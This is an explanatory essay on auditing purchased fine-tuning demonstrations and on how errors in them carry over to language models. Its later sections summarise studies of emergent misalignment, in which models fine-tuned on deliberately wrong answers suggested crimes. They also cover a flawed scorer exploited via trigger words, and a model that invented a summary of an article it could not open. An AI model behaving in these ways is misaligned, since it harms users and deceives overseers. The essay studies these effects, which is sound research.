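Dismissal costs a writer little if they can return under another name. Suppose opening a new account takes two hours of unpaid screening, worth $36 to the writer. Dismissal then costs them at most $36, however much work the project still has to offer. With a detection rate of 60 per cent and no wrongful findings, the vendor must inspect about 35 per cent of answers to deter a shortcut worth $7.50 to the writer. Identity checks make returning harder, but they require vendors to store documents and facial images that may leak, as they did at Mercor.

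The vendor can check perhaps 40 per cent of a newcomer's answers and reduce this to 10 per cent once the writer has built up a record worth protecting. If established writers also get better-paid tasks, they lose more if they have to start again. Because honest newcomers are inspected more often, they also face more wrongful findings, so appeals matter most in a writer's first weeks.

Vendors can also check suspicious answers more often. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) studies grading schemes in which the chance of a check depends on which grade a student reports and how many others report the same one. A vendor could similarly check more of the lease answers that cite no clause or took only ten minutes. Once writers learn what makes a check more likely, they will add a clause number or leave the page open longer, so the vendor should still choose some answers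 to check at random.

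## How developers audit purchased data before fine-tuning

A developer that buys answers has to decide whether to train on a whole batch, send it back or find another vendor, while a vendor uses spot-checks to help decide which writers to keep. The developer may not know who wrote each answer or how long they took. To audit a batch, it can read a sample, train a small model on the batch, or use software to look for suspicious answers.

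### Reading trial work

Before buying any demonstrations for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested the candidates who might write them. They gave candidates a few sensitive prompts that required tact and rated each trial demonstration from 1 to 7. They also measured how often candidates agreed with researchers about which texts were sensitive and which model outputs were better. They looked for an average demonstration score of 6 and 75 per cent agreement, but treated these as soft cutoffs and used their judgment to make the final choice.

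A trial like this shows what people can write when they know a researcher will read it, but it can't show how carefully they will read the lease for their three-hundredth answer, when a deadline is close and probably nobody is checking.

OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors, without testing them, to judge outputs but not to supply training data. They agreed with each other 77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the tested group. The test therefore didn't make people agree with each other more, though it may have brought their judgments closer to the researchers'.

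The demonstrations were short. Half of the answers to contractor-written prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, or about 14 words. At 250 words a minute, one person could read every answer in the project in about 30 hours, but would need nearly 300 more hours to read the prompts. Some of that reading would be repetitive, because OpenAI made several training examples from one instruction by combining it with different sets of sample answers. A mistake in one sample answer could then appear in several training examples.

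### Llama 2's approvals and its 180 examples

Meta gave candidate annotators for Llama 2 four tests. The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. In the third, candidates graded other people's answers and had to match the Meta team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. In the last, they wrote answers to at least six of 18 prompts, and the team judged whether the answers were good enough to use. Candidates chose which prompts to answer, so they could avoid tasks they disliked, such as those involving long documents.

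A team of content managers then reviewed the finished answers by hand. They corrected small mistakes themselves and rejected answers that needed major changes, with feedback for the writer. They approved an answer only if it fit the conversation so far, followed the prompt's instructions, contained no writing errors and avoided harmful content. Touvron and colleagues asked writers to be truthful, but truth isn't one of the four conditions they list for approval, so the answer that overlooked clause 14 of the lease would meet all four.

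Touvron and colleagues don't say what share of answers the content managers rejected. They also don't say whether the content managers worked for Meta or for a vendor, so these checks may have been a vendor's review stage and not an audit.

In a separate check, they compared 180 human-written answers, about 0.65 per cent of the 27,540 demonstrations they had bought before stopping, with answers from the model they had fine-tuned. To their surprise, the model's answers were often as good, so they put more of their effort into collecting comparisons, eventually gathering 1.4 million.

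This result may mean that the model had become very good, or that the human writers were not very good. A model trained on hurried answers will write hurried answers too, and someone comparing the two will find them equally good. To tell which explanation was right, Meta would have needed a third answer to each prompt, written by someone known to have taken care over it.

Touvron and colleagues recommend checking purchased data because they saw differences between vendors, but they don't name the vendors or say how large the differences were.

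### What a sample of 180 can show

Meta didn't publish a count of defects in its 180 examples or describe how it chose them. The counts below are therefore invented and assume the auditor picks answers at random and recognises every defect.

Suppose the auditor finds no defects in a sample of 180 answers. If a share p of the whole batch is defective, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁸⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1.65 per cent. The auditor can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is lower than that. In a batch of 27,540, up to about 450 answers could still be defective.

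If the auditor finds 18 defects, or 10 per cent of the sample, the true rate is probably between 6 and 15 per cent, which means between 1,700 and 4,100 defective answers.

| Answers inspected | Highest plausible defect rate if the auditor finds none | Plausible range if 10% of the sample is defective |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 3% to 22% |
| 180 | 1.65% | 6% to 15% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 7.5% to 13% |
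| 1,000 | 0.3% | 8% to 12% |

These figures hardly depend on batch size. A sample of 180 answers tells the auditor nearly as much about a batch of 27,540 as about one of 5,000. Comparing vendors takes more work, because the auditor needs a separate sample from each. If one vendor's true defect rate is 5 per cent and another's is 10 per cent, the auditor needs to read about 435 answers from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

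A developer also needs a rule for accepting or rejecting a batch. It might reject any batch with more than nine defects (5 per cent) in a sample of 180. Under this rule, a batch passes about 95 per cent of the time if its true defect rate is 3 per cent, 59 per cent of the time if the rate is 5 per cent, and about 1 per cent of the time if the rate is 10 per cent. Scale's data could therefore contain a few defects in every hundred answers even if, as it claims, AI labs accept 97 per cent of the data at the first attempt. A laxer rule or a careless auditor would allow many more defects.

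Sending back only the defective answers in the sample barely improves the batch. If the auditor finds 18 defective answers in a sample of 180 and the vendor repairs those, a batch of 27,540 with 2,754 defective answers still has 2,736. The developer gets a much better batch only if the vendor also checks and repairs the rest.

### Sampling by writer

A random sample can miss a careless writer who produced only a small part of the batch. Suppose 60 writers produced 27,540 answers, and one of them wrote 138 and took shortcuts in half of them. A random sample of 180 answers has only about a 36 per cent chance of including any of those shortcuts. If the auditor instead reads three answers from each writer, also 180 in total, the chance rises to about 88 per cent. An auditor who finds one can read ten more answers by the same writer and, if they are bad too, return that writer's work and keep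 the rest.

Sampling by writer makes the overall defect rate harder to work out, because it gives slow writers as much weight as fast ones. Suppose ten fast writers wrote 60 per cent of the batch and the other 50 wrote 40 per cent. The auditor reads three answers from each and finds these defects:

| | Answers read | Defects | Defect rate | Share of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten fast writers | 30 | 9 | 30% | 60% |
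| Fifty slower writers | 150 | 3 | 2% | 40% |

Of the 180 answers, 12 are defective, or 6.7 per cent. But one group makes up 60 per cent of the batch and has a defect rate of 30 per cent, while the other makes up 40 per cent and has a defect rate of 2 per cent. Weighting each group by its share of the batch gives a defect rate of 18.8 per cent (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 2). On piece-rate projects, where hurried writers produce the most answers, an auditor who skips this weighting will make a bad batch look good.

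To sample by writer, the developer needs the vendor to mark each answer with a code for its writer. Vendors have this information. Business Insider found 85 Scale project documents that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that some of them marked individual workers as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating". Others listed workers whom Scale had banned by mistake, so a developer should read the answers and shouldn't rely on the vendor's labels instead.

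### Defects that auditors overlook

Auditors miss defects for the same reasons that vendors' reviewers do. If they recognise only a share d of the defects they read, a clean sample shows that p × d is below 1.65 per cent, so the limit on p itself is

1.65% ÷ d

If auditors recognise 60 per cent of the defects, the true defect rate could be as high as 2.75 per cent, or about 760 of 27,540 answers. If they don't open the leases and recognise only 20 per cent, the rate could be more than 8 per cent, or about 2,300 answers. A larger sample doesn't correct for the missed defects, because auditors overlook the same kinds of defect in every answer.

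Auditors also flag some sound answers by mistake. If they catch 60 per cent of defective answers and wrongly flag 2 per cent of sound ones, they would flag about 18 answers in 180 when the true defect rate is 13.8 per cent.

A developer can estimate the detection rate, d, by adding answers with known defects to the sample. If the auditor finds 12 of 20, d is about 60 per cent, though with only 20 planted answers it could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. The planted defects should include shortcuts as well as wrong dates.

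### What it costs to inspect one item

*QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually detailed audit, but of model-generated data. The project, at Ohio State University and Amazon, trains models to search the web and write answers with citations. Models wrote the tasks, scoring rules and demonstrations.

People then inspected 200 randomly chosen items from the final training set. Ten checked the 100 tasks with verifiable answers, and five checked the 100 open-ended ones. Before starting, the inspectors practised on shared examples until they agreed more than 95 per cent of the time on every criterion.

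| What the inspectors checked | Verifiable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The question or task | 99% passed | 98% passed |
| The scoring rules | 99% passed | 96% passed |
| The program that applies the rules | 97% passed | not checked |
| The model's answer | 100% passed | 98% passed |

A single verifiable task could have more than 100 scoring rules and over 2,000 lines of code, and took more than an hour to inspect. At an hour per item, one person would need four and a half weeks to inspect 180 items, which would cost $9,000 at $50 an hour.

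Most demonstrations take less time to check. An auditor needs about eight minutes to read a 2,000-word lease and might need 15 minutes in total to check an answer against it. Inspecting 180 answers would then take 45 hours and cost $2,250. A batch of 27,540 answers at $12 each costs about $330,000, so the audit would add less than 1 per cent to the price. Cost alone is a poor reason not to audit an ordinary batch. For work that takes experts hours to check, a developer may have to accept a smaller sample and a less certain result.

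All 100 of the model's answers that were checked passed, but this is still compatible with a true error rate of up to 3 per cent. Xie and colleagues also inspected the data only after cutting 17,000 verifiable tasks to 5,934 and then removing those for which the model produced no passing answer. Developers can filter model-written answers this heavily, but discarding two thirds of the answers they buy at $12 each would be too expensive.

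### Training a small model on each batch

Developers can also test a batch without reading it. They fine-tune two copies of a small model, each on a different vendor's answers, then have people compare the two models' replies to new prompts without knowing which model wrote which reply. Both vendors should answer the same prompts, or the one with the easier prompts may appear better. Two training runs on identical data give slightly different models, so developers should repeat each run.

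Detecting a small difference between two models takes many comparisons. If people prefer one model's replies 55 per cent of the time, the developer needs about 780 comparisons for an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing this from an even split. At five minutes each, the comparisons take 65 hours, longer than inspecting 180 answers about leases.

This test measures how the data affect a model, which is what the developer cares about most. But it doesn't show which answers are bad or who wrote them, and it relies on judges who may overlook the same defects as auditors. If the judges don't open the lease either, they may prefer the model that learned to write smoothly without reading it. A batch that writers pasted from a good chatbot could even get the best result.

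### Software that looks for errors

Software can narrow down what people have to read. One method reuses the loss from fine-tuning. For an answer with T tokens and a loss of L, the software calculates

perplexity = e^(L ÷ T)

Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every token one tenth. A high value means that the model assigns low probabilities to the answer's tokens on average, so people read the answers with the highest perplexity first.

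Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of error-detection software in *Donkii*, using three sets of prompts and answers in which experts and partly automatic methods had marked the errors. All three sets contained clear errors. How well the software found them depended heavily on the detection method and the size of the model.

Suppose 1,000 answers in a batch of 10,000 are defective, and 400 of them are among the 1,000 highest-ranked answers. An auditor who reads the 1,000 highest-ranked answers will find about four times as many defects as one who reads 1,000 at random. But the defect rate in those answers is 40 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the whole batch, so the developer still needs a random sample to estimate the overall rate.

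Perplexity is likely to work best for finding garbled text, answers to the wrong question, and claims that contradict facts the model has learned. It is badly suited to finding shortcuts. A model would assign high probability to "That depends on your lease", so the hurried answer would rank near the bottom. The careful answer would rank higher because it mentions an unusual 3 per cent cap in clause 14. A developer who deleted the highest-ranked answers without reading them might therefore delete some of the best.

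A developer can also give a model the lease and the answer and ask it to grade the answer. The results in *QUEST* show why the developer should check the grader first. Before the final audit, four graduate students examined 50 of the grading programs that a model had written. Two didn't run properly, and six applied the scoring rules wrongly. Some of the faulty programs checked only the wording of an answer, not whether it was true. Others didn't mark down answers that cited no sources. A grader with either fault could pass an answer written by someone who had never opened the lease.

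After filtering, Xie and colleagues compared 110 of the programs' judgments with people's. The judgments matched in 108 cases, and in the other two the program had accepted a wrong answer. Even with agreement this high, the programs may have missed a large share of the wrong answers. If 20 of the 110 answers were wrong, the programs caught 90 per cent of them, but if only four were wrong, they caught half.

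### Reports about Scale AI's data

The public learns about bad batches mainly from leaks. Futurism summarises internal documents that Inc. magazine obtained about Scale's "Bulba Experts" programme, which was supposed to employ relevant experts to help train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of what the documents call spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning copied from a GPT model. Many of them still got paid. Scale told Inc. that it had safeguards to detect and remove spam before delivering data to customers.

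If the safeguards worked, the spam cost Scale money but did not harm Google's models. If they failed, Google could still have found the gibberish easily, because a random sample of 180 answers from a batch that is 5 per cent gibberish is almost certain to include some, and an auditor can recognise it in seconds. The copied reasoning would have been much harder to spot.

In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale, and Scale's founder went to work for Meta. Within days, Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025) reported that Scale was losing OpenAI, a major customer. OpenAI said it had decided to leave long before the investment, according to *OpenAI Begins ‘Phasing Out’ Scale AI, but It’s Not Because of Meta* (Johnivan, 2025). Even if that is true, it doesn't show whether OpenAI left because of data quality, price or something else.

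That August, TechCrunch reported, citing unnamed sources, that researchers in Meta's new AI lab considered Scale's data low quality and preferred to work with Surge AI and Mercor. A Meta spokesperson disputed the quality problems. Scale referred TechCrunch to its announcement of the investment, in which it had promised more business between the two companies.

Meta's researchers worked with the data, so they were in a good position to judge it. But the report included no defect rate and no comparison of models trained on different vendors' batches. Meta had just spent billions on Scale, so it had a reason to defend the company whether or not its researchers were right. Developers also commonly use several vendors at once, so Meta's purchases from Surge and Mercor don't prove that Scale's answers were worse. The episode is therefore weak evidence about the quality of Scale's data, and it doesn't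 show whether low pay, short deadlines or poor review was to blame for any defects.

### What developers don't disclose

Developers have commercial reasons to say little about problems with the data they buy. A company that names a bad vendor may face a legal dispute, and it also helps its rivals avoid the same mistake. Some companies train on a bad batch without noticing, and others may prefer not to admit that they bought one. Published accounts therefore probably come mostly from projects that went well.

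This secrecy limits what outsiders can conclude even from Meta's finding about vendors. The finding supports the selection view, but the better vendor may have paid its writers more or had stricter reviewers, which would fit the other two views, or it may just have received easier prompts. Meta could probably have ruled out some of these explanations from its own records, which outsiders can't see.

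A developer could make its audits more useful to others without naming anyone. For each batch, it could publish how many answers it inspected, how it chose them, what it counted as a defect, how many defects it found, and whether the auditors opened the source documents. It could also publish what the vendor paid per task, how long writers had, and how many review stages the answers went through. With this information for a few dozen batches, researchers could start to check whether writers who are paid more or given more time produce fewer defects, though only an experiment could rule out other differences between the vendors as the cause.

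## How far errors in demonstrations carry over to the model

In an earlier example, a second review stage cost $10,000 and cut the number of bad answers in a batch of 1,000 from 120 to 48. Whether that was worth the money depends on h, the average harm that each remaining bad answer does to the model.

Experiments give very different values for h. Much of the difference comes from whether the mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn.

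### Random mistakes and consistent habits

Suppose 100 writers answer questions about leases that cap rent increases at 3 per cent. Seventy write "3" and 30 write a wrong number. The wrong numbers may be random, say ten different ones that appear three times each. Or all 30 may write "5", perhaps because they copied it from an example in the instructions.

In both cases the model learns to give "3" its share of the demonstrations, 70 per cent, and is wrong 30 per cent of the time if the software picks words according to their probabilities. But developers often make a model favour its likelier words by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The chance of a right answer then becomes

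random mistakes: 0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 10 × 0.03²) = 98%

one shared mistake: 0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84%

Shortcuts can do more harm than this, because good answers vary more in their wording than stock answers do. Suppose 40 of 100 writers open with "That depends on your lease" without reading the lease, while the 60 who read it divide evenly between three other openings. The stock opening is then twice as common as any other.

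| What the 100 writers did | Good answers at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 | If the model always picks the likeliest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 right, 30 with scattered wrong numbers | 70% | 98% | 100% |
| 70 right, 30 with the same wrong number | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| 60 careful in three different wordings, 40 with the same evasive opening | 60% | 43% | 0% |

In the last row, a minority of the writers took the shortcut, and the model may take it every time.

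The example treats all the questions as alike. In a real batch each lease is different, and the model also has to learn which words suit which prompt. It can't learn a rule for an accidental mistake that nothing in the prompt predicts, but it can learn to answer without using the document, because that rule can be applied to any lease.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared the effects of random and systematic errors on small models trained from scratch. Each mathematics problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one, so a model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution half the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59 per cent of the probability, measured against every wrong solution the error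 generator could have produced. When the errors for each type of problem came from a single false rule, the figure was 49 per cent. Smaller models did not favour the correct solution in either case.

A more common test compares the correct solution with a single wrong one. On that test, the same model gave the correct solution the higher probability in 87 per cent of cases, largely because the probability of a wrong answer was spread over many forms, as in the first row of the table.

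With a different false rule, which corrupted only one step of the working, the correct solution was still slightly ahead at 56 per cent, so consistency isn't the whole explanation. Fine-tuning also starts from a model already trained on a large amount of text, which may make it less likely to pick up errors about subjects covered in that text.

In a preliminary experiment, Weber-Genzel and colleagues, who tested software for finding errors in training answers, found that correcting the errors made little difference to the model's score. They fine-tuned two copies of a three-billion-parameter model on 117 tasks, one with about 8 per cent faulty examples and the other with those examples corrected. On new tasks, the two copies scored 35.7 and 35.9 per cent on a measure of overlap with reference answers. The copy trained on the faulty examples also correctly answered some questions for which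 its training data had a wrong answer.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then looked at T0, a published model. One template in its training data asked whether two questions meant the same thing, and a data preparation mistake had paired it with a blank answer every time. When they gave T0 a prompt in this form, it always gave a blank answer.

### Varying the share of wrong answers

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a more systematic test. The researchers fine-tuned three models on tasks with 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the answers corrupted. They reversed the label on reviews classed as positive or negative, replaced answers to questions about a passage with answers to other questions, and replaced French translations of English sentences with unrelated French sentences. The table leaves out GPT-2, the oldest and smallest of the three models.

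| Task and measure | Model | No corruption | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews (accuracy) | Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions about a passage (F1 score) | Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation (BLEU score) | Qwen2-0.5B | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

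Translation hardly suffered, even when 40 per cent of the answers were replaced by nonsense. Each review has only one possible wrong label, so all the errors point the same way, and the smaller model's accuracy fell to little better than chance. The passage task is the closest to answering from a lease. Random errors did not average out there, and both models lost about seven points when 20 per cent of the answers were wrong. Llama-2 did much worse on this task with 30 per cent wrong answers than with 40, and it did better on reviews with 30 per cent wrong labels than with none, so individual figures in the table are not very reliable.

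The same researchers misspelled about a tenth of the words in the reviews, passages and source sentences, and in separate runs added grammatical errors. Neither change did much harm. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 80.6 on school-level mathematics problems after fine-tuning on clean instructions, and 80.0 when all the instructions were noisy. Faults matter in the answers, because those are what the model learns to produce. A vendor therefore gains little by paying someone to tidy up prompts that writers can already understand.

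Faults within an answer also differ in how much they harm the model. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) describes fine-tuning on long worked solutions that include backtracking and checks of earlier steps. A model trained on solutions that reached the wrong answer was only 3.2 per cent less accurate than one trained on correct solutions. Shuffling or deleting steps reduced accuracy far more. This suggests that the writer who read the lease but overlooked clause 14 does less damage than the one who never opened it, since only the second writer's hurried answer leaves out a step. However, the finding concerns reasoning that the model can check for itself, and a model can't work out from logic alone that a lease has a 3 per cent cap.

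The experiment by Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, comes closest to a developer's question but is also the hardest to interpret. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law, of which between 10 and 90 per cent were correct. Performance in finance, health and law rose steeply between 10 and 25 per cent correct and then levelled off. The models became reliable only when at least half their examples were correct.

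The paper contradicts itself about the range that matters to a buyer, 10 to 25 per cent incorrect data. Its abstract reports that this share "dramatically" degrades performance, while its results section calls the effect insignificant. The study also lacks a model fine-tuned on entirely correct answers. The point marked 100 per cent correct is GPT-4o without fine-tuning, so a gap between that and the model trained on 90 per cent correct data could come from the fine-tuning itself. Two of the three researchers worked for Invisible Technologies, a company that supplies training data and benefits if developers believe that small faults do a lot of harm.

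### Deliberately wrong answers

Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers in one subject can also change how it behaves in others. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When they then asked it for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

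To find out how many bad answers it takes to make a model misaligned, Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or encouraged something illegal or unethical. Misaligned replies appeared once subtly wrong health advice made up 25 per cent of the answers, or once insecure code made up 75 per cent.

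They also looked inside the model for patterns of activity that accompany particular kinds of text. One, which they named the "toxic persona", is strongest in quotations from morally dubious characters. It became more active when only 5 per cent of the answers were bad, before any misaligned replies appeared. They argue that the model learned many characters in pretraining, and that imitating a malicious one is an easy way to predict bad advice. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four other models and traced them to stories about villains and domination in a sample of a million web documents.

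Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write these wrong answers on purpose, so the errors all had the same source and aim, unlike the mistakes of any honest group of writers. For a more realistic test, they fine-tuned on human work that was naturally bad, including poor answers to mathematics questions and functions from real software that had security flaws. Fine-tuning on this work raised misalignment only slightly and inconsistently compared with fine-tuning on good human work, and it didn't activate the toxic persona.

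A developer therefore has little reason to fear that demonstrations with overlooked clauses will make its model malicious, though Wang and colleagues don't rule out this effect for human data that is more plainly harmful. The 25 per cent figure also isn't a safe limit for ordinary quality, since a model can give poor advice about leases without being malicious.

### Nigerian English in Llama 2

If the model picks up consistent habits, the writers' own style should be among the first things to carry over. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, looked for traces of Nigerian English in two generations of Meta's Llama models. Llama 2 came out in July 2023, before Scale AI closed its Remotasks platform to workers in Nigeria in March 2024, and Llama 3.1 came out after the closure, in July 2024.

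Chooi gave the same prompts to two versions of each model, one from before the training that turns it into an assistant and one from after. He counted how often each pair of neighbouring words occurred in the replies, and compared these counts with those from a collection of Nigerian writing and a collection of American writing. He measured the distance between two sets of counts on a scale from 0, if they are identical, to 1, if they have no word pairs in common.

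| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from US English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before assistant training | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 after | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1 before | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 after | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

Before assistant training, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 were in the same position relative to American and Nigerian English. Training moved both models away from both varieties, but it moved Llama 2 further from American English and Llama 3.1 slightly further from Nigerian English. After training, Llama 2 also tended to use "it is" and "is not", which fits the formal style that Nigerian writers tend to favour, while Llama 3.1 used "it's" and "it's not".

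The shifts are very small, and Chooi gives no margin of error for them. Nigerians may not have worked on Llama 2. Chooi infers that they did from how widely AI companies used Scale and from Meta's later investment in it. Meta changed much else between the two models, and may have asked for a more formal tone in 2023. The Nigerian and American collections also cover different kinds of writing. Assistant training includes people's choices between answers as well as demonstrations, so even a real effect might not come from what the workers wrote.

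The study is weakest on its best-known question, whether Nigerian workers are the reason chatbots use the word "delve" so often. The word appeared 7 times in Llama 2's replies and 12 times in a slightly larger sample from Llama 3.1, which was supposedly trained without Nigerian workers. Chooi draws no conclusion from such small counts. A better test would be to collect answers to the same prompts from two groups of writers and fine-tune a copy of one base model on each group's answers. Chooi also suggests checking for Kenyan and Philippine English, because Remotasks shut out Kenyans at the same time as Nigerians, but not Filipinos.

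### Small, careful sets

If a model needs only a few demonstrations, a developer can make sure that every one is good. In the best-known example, LIMA (2023), Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. People judged its replies as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 per cent of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues argued that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it the style in which to reply. Meta stopped buying demonstrations for Llama 2 at 27,540 because it similarly believed that quality mattered more than quantity.

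*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) reports on Llama 3 models fine-tuned on different numbers of factual questions, to be answered without looking anything up. The models did best with 240 examples. Adding more brought no improvement and often made them considerably worse. With 1,920 examples, the result depended heavily on how well the model had already learned the facts in them.

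This test measures whether a model can still recall what it learned in pretraining, and extra fine-tuning can disturb that recall. It doesn't show that 240 examples are enough to teach a model to read leases, since the terms of a new lease were never in its pretraining data. In addition, developers in 2026 buy demonstrations mainly for tasks their models do badly, where style is not the problem.

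A small set is cheaper to check in full. At 15 minutes an answer and $50 an hour, an auditor can check 1,000 answers against their sources for $12,500. Checking 27,540 would cost about $344,000, more than the answers themselves at $12 each. But each fault the auditor misses makes up a larger share of a small set. A writer's habit that appears in 20 answers affects 2 per cent of a set of 1,000, compared with less than 0.1 per cent of a set of 27,540.

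### When filtering hurts

Removing the worst data doesn't always help. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) found no improvement when they excluded summary comparisons made by the workers who agreed least with the researchers.

This may be because even the least proficient workers, on the most difficult comparisons, agreed with the researchers about 65 per cent of the time. Such votes push the scoring model in the right direction more often than not, so removing them loses information. Taking the majority of three votes on the same pair raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. It would have reached 81 per cent if the workers' mistakes had been independent and the researchers always right. The team still usually collected one vote per pair so that it could cover more pairs.

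Errors in demonstrations don't cancel out as errors in votes do, so the 2020 result is weak evidence for keeping bad demonstrations. It does show that filtering has a drawback, which is larger when the filter makes mistakes. In a batch of 10,000 demonstrations with 1,000 defective ones, a filter might remove 60 per cent of the defective answers and 10 per cent of the sound ones. The defect rate would fall from 10 to 4.7 per cent, but the developer would lose 900 sound answers. If the filter relies on perplexity, many of those may be careful answers about unusual leases. Returning flagged answers to their writers avoids this loss.

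Rejected answers can also serve as examples of what to avoid. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on correct answers to school science questions. The correct answers became more probable, but the model didn't learn to distinguish them sharply from the most plausible wrong ones. It distinguished them better when training also made wrong answers less probable. A developer could pair the hurried answer about the lease with the careful one in this way, if a reviewer had noticed the difference.

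### What later training removes

Developers usually follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. This could remove a bad habit the model learned from its demonstrations. If the model reads the lease in 43 per cent of its attempts, and the scorer checks each answer against the lease, the model will soon read it more often. But if the model never reads the lease, the scorer has no good attempt to reward. If the scorer doesn't read the lease either, training may strengthen the model's habit of answering without it.

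*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) examines how errors in the scoring program affect training. When the program accepted 20 per cent of incorrect answers at random, training took longer but still worked well, and a Qwen model answered correctly on its first attempt 84 per cent of the time. When the program consistently accepted answers that were close but wrong, the figure was 67 per cent. For another model, OLMo, the figures were 90 and 51 per cent. The two programs may have accepted different numbers of wrong answers, which could explain part of the gap.

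A flaw in the scorer did no harm if the model never came across it. In one run, the scorer wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", but the model never wrote that word during training and learned as well as it would have with a sound scorer. When the trigger was "Certainly", an instruction-tuned model got stuck at a much lower level of performance than one without that tuning. This suggests that demonstrations could still matter after reinforcement learning, because they influence which answers a model tries and so which of the scorer's flaws it finds. That is only an inference, because the experiment didn't trace any fault from a writer's demonstrations to the finished model.

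Further fine-tuning on good answers can also undo damage from bad ones. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated the misaligned replies. Training on correct but unrelated health advice worked nearly as well, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. So if bad demonstrations have taught a model to answer without reading the lease, good answers about chemistry may improve its general conduct without teaching it to read leases. Wang and colleagues advise developers to check data most carefully near the end of training, when less training remains to correct any errors.

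### Errors in model-written answers

A developer can avoid tired and hurried writers by having a model write the demonstrations, but models make errors too. Weber-Genzel and colleagues examined Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. In one example, the prompt asked for a summary of a New York Times article and gave only its web address. The model could not open the page but wrote a summary anyway. In another, it correctly set up a mean as 34 divided by 5 but gave the result as 6.4 instead of 6.8.

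Inventing the summary is the same shortcut as answering a question about a lease without opening it. Better pay or a longer deadline would not prevent it in a model, which earns nothing by saving time. When one model writes the whole set, it is also likely to take the shortcut in the same way throughout, whereas one person's bad habit affects only the answers that person wrote. Model-written sets may therefore contain fewer errors than human-written ones but do more harm per error, because more of the errors are consistent.

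When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written data, even good data, it began to produce slightly incoherent replies within five to ten training steps. They then had GPT-4o make minimal changes to the human answers. Many of the changes were hardly noticeable at a glance, but models trained on the rewritten answers were more coherent. They suspect that the original wording was too different from what the model would have written itself.

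A developer could use the same method on purchased demonstrations, rewording them to suit the model while keeping the expert's content. This would make the answers easier to learn from, but a light rewrite preserves the writer's mistakes. Unless the rewriting model also receives the lease and instructions to check the answer against it, the answer that overlooked clause 14 will still omit the 3 per cent cap.
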